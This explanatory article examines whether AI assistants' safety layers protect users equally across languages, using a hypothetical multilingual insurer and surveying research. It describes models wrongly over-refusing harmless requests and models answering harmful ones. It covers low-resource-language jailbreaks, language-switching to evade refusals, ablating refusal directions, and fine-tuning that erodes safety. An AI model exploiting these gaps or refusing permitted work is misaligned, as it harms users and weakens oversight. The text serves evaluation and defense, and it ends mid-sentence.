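# Do prompts and content filters protect users equally well in every language?

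## The safety layers of an AI assistant and the question of language

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary written language. It is built around a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to produce new text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Because that text includes many languages, one model can usually converse in dozens of them, and companies often offer the same assistant in many countries. They also add safeguards around the model to keep it from, for example, helping somebody commit a crime or encouraging a person to harm themselves. Most of that safety work happens in English. A safeguard that works well in English may work less well in another language, where it can let harmful text through or block harmless text.

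A hypothetical insurer sells life and motor policies in Britain, Germany and Kenya, and runs one support assistant in English, German and Swahili. It rents the model from a cloud provider, which also supplies the content filters. The insurer's own staff write only the instructions.

### One message through the layers

A customer in Mombasa writes to the assistant in Swahili. Her brother died by suicide in March, and she asks whether his life insurance still pays out and which papers to send. Her message is harmless, but every safety layer can misjudge it.

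Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models*, written for companies that rent OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, sorts the safeguards into four layers: the model and its training, the filters around it, the application with the developer's instructions, and "positioning", or what the company tells users about the assistant's limits. A user may see positioning first, as a notice that answers can contain mistakes, which helps only if she can read it. Her message then goes to a filter.

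A content filter is a classifier, separate from the model, that checks the user's text, the model's answer or both, and can block them. Some filters, called guard models, are themselves language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The filters that Microsoft sells as "guardrails" grade text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The developer chooses the grade at which the filter acts (its threshold) and whether it blocks the text or only labels it.

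A message about a suicide is hard for such a filter to classify. Microsoft counts neutral mentions of self-harm, in medicine or statistics for example, as safe. Its example of the next severity level is a plea for advice from someone who has had thoughts of self-harm since a friend's suicide. The sister's question surely belongs in the safe category, but it is close to the line, and the filter has to classify it in Swahili. Microsoft trained and tested these classifiers in eight languages, which include German but not Swahili.

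If the message passes, the application adds it after the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions. Prompt engineering means wording such instructions and examples to shape a model's behaviour without retraining it. Microsoft's *Safety system messages*, a guide for developers, includes a complete system prompt for the support assistant of a fictional electronics shop. The sample defines the assistant's role, confines it to the shop's own products and policies, forbids legal, medical and financial advice, and supplies ready-made sentences for questions it cannot answer and for abusive users. The insurer could adapt it in an afternoon. But the whole prompt, including the ready-made sentences, is in English, so the model receives a page of English rules followed by three lines of Swahili.

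The ban on financial advice also needs care here, because a question about a payout is close to a financial question, and an assistant that applied the ban broadly would refuse to help the sister. Microsoft warns that instructions can make an assistant less useful if they are too broad or strict, and that determined users can bypass them.

The model then responds. Whether it answers or declines a request depends largely on its safety training, which comes after pretraining (the first, long phase of learning from raw text) and teaches the model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The model's developer does this training. The insurer cannot redo it and will often know little about which languages it included.

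A filter also checks the answer before it reaches the customer in Mombasa. Life policies often have a clause about suicide, so a good answer has to mention it, and this filter has to handle the same awkward case in the model's Swahili instead of the customer's. If the assistant can look up the brother's policy, there are more points at which something harmful could get through. Microsoft offers checks, still in preview, on what such an assistant sends to a database and what comes back, but they run only where the developer has included them.

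Which layers can stop a harmful message depends on its content. Suppose a customer asks how to word a false accident report so that the claim goes through. This may well be the most common harmful request an insurer receives, but none of Microsoft's four harm categories covers fraud. A filter with only those categories could let the text pass in all three languages and still be working as defined. Only the model's safety training and the insurer's instructions could then stop the assistant from helping, so a good filter score in Swahili would not be evidence that the assistant handles this request safely.

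### Two errors for the filter and two for the model

Recall is the share of harmful texts that a filter catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags. A single accuracy figure would hide whether the errors are missed harmful texts or wrongly flagged harmless ones. This matters in customer service, where harmless messages vastly outnumber harmful ones. If the assistant receives 10,000 Swahili messages a month, 20 of them harmful, a filter with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% will catch 18 harmful messages, miss 2, and wrongly stop about 200 harmless ones.

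The model can make two kinds of error: answering a harmful request, or declining a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. Its unsafe response rate is the share of harmful test requests that it answers. Some replies fall between answering and declining. Microsoft notes that newer models are more likely to tone down a sensitive answer than to refuse altogether, so testers have to decide beforehand how to count toned-down answers.

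Stacking the layers reduces one kind of error and increases the other. A harmful request does its damage only if it gets past the input filter, the model and the output filter. A harmless request, though, succeeds only if none of them stops it. To take invented figures again, suppose that each of the three misses 10% of harmful cases, independently of the others. Then one harmful request in a thousand gets through the whole chain:

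0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If each of the three layers misses 40% of harmful messages in a weaker language, 64 in a thousand get past all three. Each layer's miss rate is four times as high as in the stronger language, which makes the combined miss rate 64 times as high. If each layer wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, the three together block about 3%, and if each wrongly blocks 5%, they block about 14%.

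It is optimistic to assume that the layers fail independently. If all three are weak in Swahili for the same reason, such as a shortage of Swahili text to build them with, they will tend to miss the same messages. In the worst case, the later layers catch nothing that the first one missed, and the full 40% gets through.

### The languages behind each layer

There is good reason to suspect a shared cause of that kind. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) describe most methods of safety training, and most tests for it, as designed primarily for languages with plenty of data, above all English. The methods need many labelled examples and a steady supply of human judgements, and many languages have little of either. Developers therefore rely on cross-lingual transfer, in which a model applies what it learned in one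 language to another. The review concludes that safety learned in English does not carry over reliably.

Safety research has also concentrated on English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the gap between English and other languages was growing, and that even widely used languages such as German got little attention. The insurer should therefore check its German service as well as its Swahili one.

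Microsoft tells customers in its transparency note for the Azure OpenAI models that the models were trained primarily in English and that "Languages other than English will experience worse performance." It adds that some varieties of English may fare worse than standard American English. The warning is candid but very general. It covers everything from GPT-3 to the GPT-5 series and applies equally to German and Swahili, with no figure for either.

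The statement is also not obviously about safety, because it appears under the heading "Quality of service". But elsewhere in the same note, Microsoft includes "not generating harmful outputs" in good performance. On that reading, Microsoft is telling customers to expect weaker safety outside English too, but leaving them to find out how much weaker.

### How the concern arose

Researchers commonly classify languages as high-resource or low-resource by how much digital text is available for training. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a language's share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. They counted languages with a share above 1% as high-resource, those below 0.1% as low-resource, and those in between as medium-resource. German is well above the 1% threshold, while Swahili is low-resource.

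Three studies from 2023 measured how the safety of AI models varies by language. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered about 1% of harmful requests in English and between 16% and 53% in four low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues, who created the MultiJail test set, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both about three times as likely to give harmful answers in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the XSafety test set, found that all four models tested were less safe outside English. ChatGPT, for example, gave unsafe answers in 1.0% of English cases and 14.7% of German ones.

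The German figure is surprising for a high-resource language, especially as ChatGPT's average on MultiJail for three other high-resource languages was only 4.3%. The difference may be partly due to the content of the two test sets. Besides crime, XSafety covers insults, prejudice and everyday morality, where a model may well fail more often. Comparing languages within one test set is therefore more informative than comparing results across sets. A language's share of the web is also an imperfect guide to its share of a given model's training data. Chinese is high-resource by the Common Crawl measure, but Wang and colleagues point out that it made up just 0.13% of the pretraining data of Meta's LLaMA-2.

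For the insurer, the most relevant fact about the threefold difference is that it appeared without any attempt to defeat the safeguards. Deng and colleagues distinguished people who set out to defeat them from people who simply write in their own language, and found the difference in the second group. A customer in distress who asks in Swahili about ways to hurt herself belongs to that group.

Vendors have since replaced the models of 2023, so those rates are out of date. Newer tests may not reach the model at all. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) put 2,680 harmful requests in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese to 14 models. Most were modestly less safe outside English, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores in every language. Those scores came entirely from the providers' filters, which blocked every request before it reached the model, so they don't show how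 either model would respond to a harmful request in Portuguese. They also don't show whether the filters let harmless requests through, because the test included none, and a filter that blocked everything would have scored just as well.

An insurer that tested only its finished assistant could be misled in the same way. The filter would hide the model's weakness in one language until somebody changed the threshold or the company moved to another provider. Testing each layer separately takes some effort, since Microsoft, for example, lets only approved customers switch off the filters on the models it sells directly. At a minimum, the tester has to record which layer stopped each message.

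The insurer has to answer three questions separately for English, German and Swahili. First, does the model decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones without a filter? Second, do the instructions work when the staff wrote them in English and the customer writes in another language, or mixes two in one message? (Lemofouet and colleagues note that such code-switching is a normal way of communicating in much of Africa.) Third, does the filter catch harmful text in that language while letting through harmless messages, such as a sister's question about her brother's policy?

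## How training mainly on English changes behaviour in other languages

A developer's choices before safety training partly determine whether a model declines a harmful request in Swahili. The developer collects mostly English text and builds a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces. Pretraining on those pieces shapes how the model represents each language internally, and safety training builds on those representations. Researchers have tested some of these effects in experiments, but others are still inferences.

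### The share of text in each language

Few developers publish the mix of languages in their pretraining data, but Meta did in its 2023 paper on LLaMA-2. English accounted for 89.7% of the data, and another 8.4% had no identifiable language, partly because it was program code. German came next with 0.17%, just ahead of French. Swahili is missing from Meta's table, where the smallest share listed is 0.005%. English had more than 500 times German's share and at least 17,000 times Swahili's. Newer models probably have a more even mix, but outsiders cannot check this for most of them.

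Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) argue in *Lost in the Tower of Babel* that such models are multilingual only incidentally. The developer trained on the web to get a capable model, and ability in other languages was a side effect. Without a decision about how well the model should work in each language, there is no standard for judging whether it falls short. Mukherjee and colleagues would prefer "multilingualism by design", with explicit goals and tests for each language from the start.

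Researchers asked five leading models of early 2026 which languages they supported, wording the question 20 different ways. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each named 187 languages across the 20 lists. Llama 4 Maverick named from 1 to 183, depending on the wording, and English was the only language it named every time. The models rarely declined a task because of its language. In stories, conversations, translations and programming tasks across 203 languages, they typically answered more than 94% of the time, though some answers were in the wrong language and some translations were poor.

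This is good evidence that the models' abilities are uneven and that what they output about those abilities is unreliable. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because we can learn little about what a developer intended from a list its model generated. Mukherjee and colleagues also did not test harmful requests, so the link between incidental ability and weak safety is still an inference.

### How a tokenizer divides text

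A language model works with tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. A common way to build the vocabulary is to start with single characters, or the bytes that encode them, then find the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text and add it as a new token. Repeating this step, perhaps 100,000 times, turns common strings into single tokens. If the sample is mostly English, English words take up most of the vocabulary.

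The tokenizer will then probably keep "insurance" as one token but split the Swahili word *alijiua*, "he killed himself", into several. A grammarian would divide it into a-li-ji-ua, roughly "he", past tense, "self" and "kill". The tokenizer divides it according to letter statistics, and one possible piece, *ua*, is also the Swahili word for a flower. Languages in some other scripts have a further disadvantage, because the standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Hindi or Gujarati one.

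OpenAI gave a concrete count when it announced GPT-4o in May 2024. It took one short greeting in 20 languages and counted the tokens with its previous tokenizer and with the new one. Four of the languages show the range:

| Language | Previous tokenizer | GPT-4o's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 |
| German | 34 | 29 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 |

With the previous tokenizer, the Gujarati greeting needed more than five times as many tokens as the English one. With the new one, it needed about 1.4 times as many, so a developer can remove most of this disadvantage by changing the tokenizer. Swahili was not among the 20 languages, but it uses the Latin alphabet, so its disadvantage is probably smaller than Gujarati's was.

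Extra tokens make a message slower and more expensive to process. The model must also infer meaning from shorter, less informative fragments. This plausibly makes harm harder to recognise, but testing it directly would require two models that differ only in their tokenizers.

### What languages share inside a model

A language model has an internal state for each token, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. In 2024 Wendler and colleagues, in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave LLaMA-2 simple tasks such as translating a French word into Chinese, and converted the state at each layer into the word it most resembled. In the middle layers this was often the English word, and the Chinese word appeared only near the last layer. They interpreted this to mean that the model works with concepts that are shared between languages but lie closer to English than to other languages.

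Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar pattern in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. Information about the language of a request fades in the middle of the network and then returns. They trained a simple classifier to identify, from the model's internal state, which of six languages a request was in. It was right 99.6% of the time at an early layer, 40% in the middle and 96% at the end, compared with 17% for random guessing.

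The same middle layers contain information about harm. To locate it, Kompella and Mahajan made a subtraction for each language:

harm direction = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests

The result is an arrow pointing from the harmless requests towards the harmful ones. The English arrow pointed in nearly the same direction as those for the Indian languages, scoring about 0.90 against them on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. But it was about one and a half times as long as any of the others, which means that harmful and harmless requests lay further apart in English.

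Sarvam-30B also reasoned in writing before answering, and 90% to 95% of this text was in Latin characters even when the conversation was in an Indian language. The model still reasoned largely in English although its developers had Indian languages in mind from the start, which complicates the case for multilingualism by design.

Experiments have shown that open models use shared internal states for different languages. Anthropic also reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses many of the same internal features for English, French and Chinese. But outsiders cannot read the internal states of the leading commercial models, so the evidence on refusals comes almost entirely from smaller, open ones.

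### Safety training helps some languages more than others

If languages share so much, safety training in one might help in all of them. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Language Barrier*, using the smallest version of LLaMA-2. They translated the same safety examples into five high-resource and five low-resource languages. The low-resource ones included Hausa, Igbo and Urdu, which do not appear in Meta's table of language shares. They tried training the model to imitate good answers, and they also tried reinforcement learning, in which a second model scored the answers and the training rewarded high scores. They also tested Meta's own chat version.

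Their measure leaves out irrelevant answers and gives the harmful share of the rest:

| Version of LLaMA-2 | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| After imitating good answers | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Before safety training, the model was about equally unsafe in high-resource and low-resource languages, with a gap of 3 points. Meta's training made it safer in both groups but helped high-resource languages more, which widened the gap to more than 21 points. In the two experimental versions, every language received the same safety examples, so unequal amounts of safety data cannot explain their results. The scoring model was also weaker in low-resource languages, where it picked the better of two answers 49% of the time, no better than chance,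 compared with 63% in high-resource languages.

Shen and colleagues concluded that pretraining is the root cause. This is an inference, and their most direct test only partly supports it. They repeated the imitation training on a version of LLaMA-2 that had received extra pretraining in many languages. The harmful share fell by 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them did not change. Poor translation could also explain the gap. A translation program produced the safety examples, and if its Igbo was poor, the model had worse examples to learn from in Igbo.

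### One refusal direction for many languages

Experiments on English had already suggested that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal states. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind XSafety, examined whether refusal in other languages depends on the same direction. They translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages and found the direction by the same kind of subtraction that Kompella and Mahajan used.

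The researchers then removed the English refusal direction from the models' internal states, and the models began to answer harmful requests in every language tested. Removing directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai had the same effect, with unsafe response rates near or above 90% across languages. Adding the direction had the opposite effect, cutting the unsafe response rate in Google's Gemma-2-9B to zero in most languages. Because the researchers changed the internal states directly, these results show cause and effect rather than just a correlation.

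Yoruba, a low-resource language of West Africa, was the exception. Gemma answered 58% of harmful requests in Yoruba, and adding the English direction only reduced this to 28%.

Shen and colleagues found that safety training has little effect in low-resource languages, while Wang and colleagues found that nearly all languages share one refusal mechanism. Both findings can be right if harmful requests trigger that mechanism less reliably in some languages than in others. A model would then still be able to refuse in those languages, but it would be less likely to recognise that a request is harmful.

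Wang and colleagues favour this explanation. They report that harmful and harmless requests form two clearly separate groups in English and overlap more in other languages. However, their own figures don't fully support the explanation. On their score, where higher values mean cleaner separation, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B got 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. If separation alone determined safety, the model should have been safer in Yoruba than in German, but it answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

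### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model's internal states may clearly show that a request is harmful, yet the model may still not refuse it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses any request whose internal harm score is above 10. In English, harmful requests score about 14 and harmless ones about 3. In Swahili, harmful requests score about 8 and harmless ones about 1. An observer could separate the harmful Swahili requests from the harmless ones with a cutoff of 5, but the model would answer all of them.

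In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) looked for this pattern in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They paired 385 harmful requests with harmless ones that differ in only a few words, translated them into 17 other languages and sorted the 18 languages into four tiers by the amount of training data. For each language they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal states to predict whether a request is harmful. They measured each probe by the chance that it scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

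In the top three tiers, which include German and Swahili, the probes scored at least 0.85. But the models' behaviour changed sharply between the second tier and the third. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 8% of plainly translated harmful requests in the top tier and more than 70% in the bottom two. Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 96% in Swahili. In the third tier, the models still held information about harm, but it usually did not lead them to refuse. In the lowest tier, the probes for Yoruba and Zulu scored close to chance in the later layers, so that information had largely disappeared.

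Swahili did worse than the rest of its tier. In all three models, harmful and harmless Swahili requests barely differed along the main refusal direction, even though the probes could separate them using other information in the model's internal state. So the explanation that models fail to recognise harm fits the lowest tier best. It is only partly right for Swahili, because the models contain information about the harm in a form that does little to trigger a refusal.

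Ifebi and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, since a probe can show that information is present in a model but not that the model uses it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, went further and changed the models' internal states. They tested three models of similar size in 23 languages. On average, the models declined 88% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 44% in low-resource ones.

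They applied a harm direction from ten high-resource languages to the others. It still separated harmful from harmless requests well, but harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, much as in the invented example. Adding more of the direction restored refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it. The researchers then built a switch that adds the direction only when a request appears harmful. After calibration with 32 harmful and 32 harmless Swahili examples, Qwen2.5-7B refused 57% of harmful Swahili requests, up from 23%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.0% to 10.4%.

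This is strong evidence that weak signals cause some, but not all, of the failures. About two thirds of the harmful requests that Qwen still answered in low-resource languages had set off the switch. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were requests that the switch had misclassified as harmless. Refusal rates for the same language can also vary widely between models. Without any intervention, Qwen declined 23% of harmful Swahili requests, Llama 39% and Gemma 86%. A shortage of Swahili text on the web cannot explain that spread, since it is the same for all three.

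The two studies disagree about Yoruba. In *Minionese*, the harm signal fades almost to nothing, while Aziz and colleagues could still detect it well above chance. The test sets may explain part of this difference. Aziz and colleagues extended Wang and colleagues' set, which takes its harmless requests from a general collection of everyday instructions. Those requests differ from the harmful ones in topic as well as in harm, so a classifier can succeed partly by recognising the topic. That is much harder with the near-identical pairs in *Minionese*.

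In Sarvam-30B, too, the harm signal was present but often didn't lead to a refusal. When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened the harm direction at every step of the answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had been answering, and 4% of the harmless ones. The change that produces the refusal came late in the network, where the languages had little in common. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its 128 specialised sub-networks. In the middle layers, English and the Indian languages shared many of the sub-networks most closely linked to harm, but by the last layer they shared almost none. Kompella and Mahajan suggest this may be why refusal can fail in one language alone, but they have not yet tested it directly.

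The shared refusal mechanism is also weaker in some languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the work of Wang and colleagues on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages. Without any intervention, the model answered 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut the Belarusian figure to 1%, but the Bashkir and Tajik figures fell only to 41% and 43%. Refusal directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik hardly worked, even in those languages. Belarusian may benefit from its closeness to Russian. Tajik is close to Persian but seems to gain little from it, perhaps because it uses a different script.

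Sometimes the failure comes earlier, when the model does not understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could identify what a request was asking for 99% of the time in English, but only 10% to 48% of the time in four lower-resource languages. Harmful answers fell from 64% in English to 53% in those languages, but refusals stayed at about 25% and unusable text increased. A model that becomes more fluent in such a language could therefore become more dangerous in it, unless its refusals also improve.

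All of this evidence comes from open models, most far smaller than those behind current commercial assistants, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for a leading model of late 2026. There is still reason to check such a model, because a model can interpret a request correctly and contain the information that the request is harmful, yet answer it anyway.

### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety in one language

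A company can disturb this chain without noticing when it fine-tunes a model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at a particular job. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when those examples are all harmless.

They generated 1,000 everyday questions and answers in English, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the largest with 4 billion parameters, on each of the nine versions separately. They repeated every run three times because chance affects the outcome. Native speakers corrected translations of 440 harmful requests, which were then put to each model, first in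 English and then in the language of its fine-tuning.

The largest rise was in Gemma-3-4B, which answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned it in Portuguese. Its English results hardly changed when they fine-tuned it in English, and generally improved when they fine-tuned it in other languages. A developer who tested only in English would have concluded that the model was as safe as before, or safer.

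A large multiple such as the four-fold figure can start from a small number, because models usually answered fewer harmful requests outside English to begin with. But the rise can also be large in absolute terms. The smaller Gemma-3-1B went from answering 18% of harmful Portuguese requests to 60%, and the English test also clearly showed the problem. With gentler settings, the Portuguese figure was still 43%.

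The direction of the change depended on the model. Qwen3-0.6B mostly became less willing to answer harmful requests, but it also became less willing to answer harmless ones, which suggests general damage more than better safety. In a smaller trial with models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, the Qwen models again answered fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning, but Llama-3.1-8B answered more of them in English. Scores on a general knowledge test did not reliably predict these changes, so a model can keep its abilities while its safety changes.

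Hawkins and colleagues also compared the models' internal states before and after fine-tuning. In five of the six models, fine-tuning in English changed these states more than fine-tuning in any other language, yet the English-tuned models often stayed closest to their original behaviour. The reason is still unclear.

The insurer's staff only write instructions, so for now this risk lies with their provider. That would change if the staff fine-tuned an open model on old claims letters in German. Although the letters would be harmless and results on the English test might even improve, the assistant could still become less safe for German customers.

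## How evenly current models decline harmful requests across languages

In widely used languages, most recent models are roughly as safe as they are in English. The differences are larger in languages with little training data, and larger still in some models once they can fetch web pages. But the measured size of these differences depends a good deal on how the tester counts unsafe responses.

### Four languages with plenty of data

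*AIR-BENCH Live* covers 335 kinds of risk, with two requests for each in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. An LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, scored refusals 1, partial or evasive answers 0.5 and full compliance 0. Twelve models remain after excluding GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose filters hid their behaviour.

For each model, the published comparison sets the English score against the score for all four languages together. The combined score was 0.03 lower on average. That understates the gap, because a quarter of the requests behind the combined score are the English ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the largest drop, scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, so its average in the other three languages must have been about 0.49:

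(4 × 0.53 − 0.65) ÷ 3 = 0.49

It therefore lost 0.16 outside English, where the published comparison shows 0.12. The same correction makes every difference a third larger and brings the average drop to just under 0.04. Eight of the twelve models show the range:

| Model | English | All four languages | Outside English (calculated) | Difference from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 | −0.03 |
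| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 | +0.04 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 | −0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 | −0.04 |

With 670 English requests per model, chance alone can move a score by about 0.03, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the three largest are less likely to be. *AIR-BENCH Live* suggests that safety training carries over to other languages less reliably in models that are smaller or less thoroughly safety-trained. The two Llama models fit that explanation, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, lost very little. Qwen3-235B lost 0.09 even though Alibaba built it to be multilingual, so broad language coverage in pretraining evidently doesn't guarantee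 equally broad safety.

Scores varied far more between models than between these four languages. Overall scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On fraud, the scores were 1.00 for Haiku, 0.82 for Grok 4.3, 0.25 for GPT-4o and 0 for Mistral Large.

A small difference between languages can also mean that a model is unsafe in all of them, since a model that complies with nearly every request in English can't do much worse in Portuguese. On advice in heavily regulated industries, half of the twelve models scored below 0.10 across the four languages.

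These scores are probably lower than ordinary use would produce, because half the requests were altered to make them harder to refuse. All four languages have plenty of training data, so the results give the insurer some idea of what to expect in German but very little for Swahili.

### Scores that pool several languages

Developers can test their own models without the filters that interfere with outsiders' tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic ran these tests without its additional production safeguards. It tested each model once with no system prompt and once with the system prompt of its chat service, claude.ai.

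| Model | Unsafe responses, no system prompt | Unsafe responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

An earlier Anthropic card covers Claude Opus 4.8, which *AIR-BENCH Live* could observe only behind a filter. Without the filter or a system prompt, the model gave unsafe responses to 2.0% of harmful requests in the same seven languages.

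Fable 5.1's figure is higher than Opus 5's mostly because of questions about illegal drugs, where it tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details, often while discouraging use. Anthropic graded such answers strictly. The system prompt on claude.ai removed most of the failures, so a company that uses the model without similar instructions should expect results closer to those in the first column.

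Each of these figures pools all seven languages, so it could hide large differences between them. If every language has the same number of requests, Fable 5.1's 5.33% could mean about 5% in each, or about 37% in one (7 × 5.33) and none in the other six. Nothing suggests that the second case is true. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between the same seven languages. But it also reports an average that hides a weak spot in one topic, since Mythos Preview had a harmless response rate of 97.84% overall but failed on more than a quarter of the requests about illegal and controlled substances.

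Neither German nor Swahili is among the seven languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* covers both, but it measures ability rather than refusals. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.5% of its English score in German and 99.2% in Swahili, and the smaller Claude Opus 5.5 reaches 98.3% in Swahili. If a model this capable answers a harmful request in Swahili, poor comprehension is unlikely to be the reason, and the answer will probably be fluent enough to use.

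### Languages with little data

Much wider surveys exist, but they need careful reading. *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), from Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual data for AI, describes a test of ten models in 79 languages. According to the company's press release (2025), the risk of a harmful response in low-resource languages is up to four or five times the English level. Unsafe response rates for hate and discrimination, one of the best protected categories in English, rose from below 10% in English to between 40% and 50% in several low-resource languages. Protection weakened much less in some models than in others.

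The loss of safety also varied by language family. This pattern is hard to interpret because languages in the same family often have both similar grammar and a similar shortage of data. For example, Swahili, Yoruba and Igbo are all Niger-Congo languages, and all have far less text online than English or German.

One aim of the test was to see whether translation alone could turn requests that a model refused in English into unsafe responses. The resulting rate is relevant to evasion, but it is easy to misread because it leaves out requests that the model answered in English and would have refused in the other language. Suppose a hypothetical model has a 90% chance of refusing any harmful request in either English or Swahili, so it is equally safe in both. Out of 1,000 requests, it refuses 900 in English. Given those 900 again in Swahili, it answers about 90, which could be mistaken for a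 10% loss of safety through translation. But it would also refuse, in Swahili, about 90 of the 100 requests that it answered in English.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) repeats the best-known number in this field, the 2023 finding that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages raised GPT-4's failure rate from under 1% to 79%. That figure counts a request as answered if GPT-4 answered it in at least one of several languages, so it describes someone who switches languages until one works. The failure rates for single languages, 16% to 53%, are closer to the experience of someone who writes only in Zulu.

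Translation quality is also a problem with 79 languages. A garbled request may no longer be harmful or make sense, and garbling is most common in the languages where models are also weakest. *AfriGuard* (2026) provides a partial check by comparing requests in ten African languages with their English translations. The models refused few unsafe requests in most of the African languages and more in English. Swahili and Amharic were among the few exceptions, with higher refusal rates in some cases. The classifier used to count refusals was not built for African languages and could cut off long answers, but the researchers found a similar pattern with their own detectors.

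Specialising in African languages did not clearly make models' refusals more even across languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) put 400 harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The models included mainly English, broadly multilingual and Africa-focused ones. Most refused less often in the two African languages than in English. In Nigerian Pidgin, which draws most of its vocabulary from English, requests involving cultural stereotypes were the most likely to get past the models' safeguards.

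AI safety institutes and government offices from several countries, led by Singapore and including Kenya, tested two open models with more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages, among them Swahili. The safeguards were consistently weakest against jailbreaks (deliberate attempts to get round them), especially outside English, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

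The overall pattern has many exceptions. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared four open models in English and five Indian languages and found gaps in both directions. In another comparison of 61 model configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Even the direction of the difference therefore needs to be measured for each model and language.

### When the assistant can fetch a web page

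An assistant with web access can stop a harmful request by declining to fetch a page, or by fetching it and then declining to help. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* measured these two decisions separately in ten models. The researchers paired each of 296 harmful requests with the address of a page that directly assisted with the harm. They translated the requests into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, but left the pages and the assistant's instructions in English.

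In English, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of the harmful requests. In the other languages, the average was 67.4%, and it rose in every model. Four of the ten are commercial models, and for these the share of harmful answers after fetching also rose on average. Multiplying the two rates gives the approximate share of harmful requests that ended in a harmful answer by this route:

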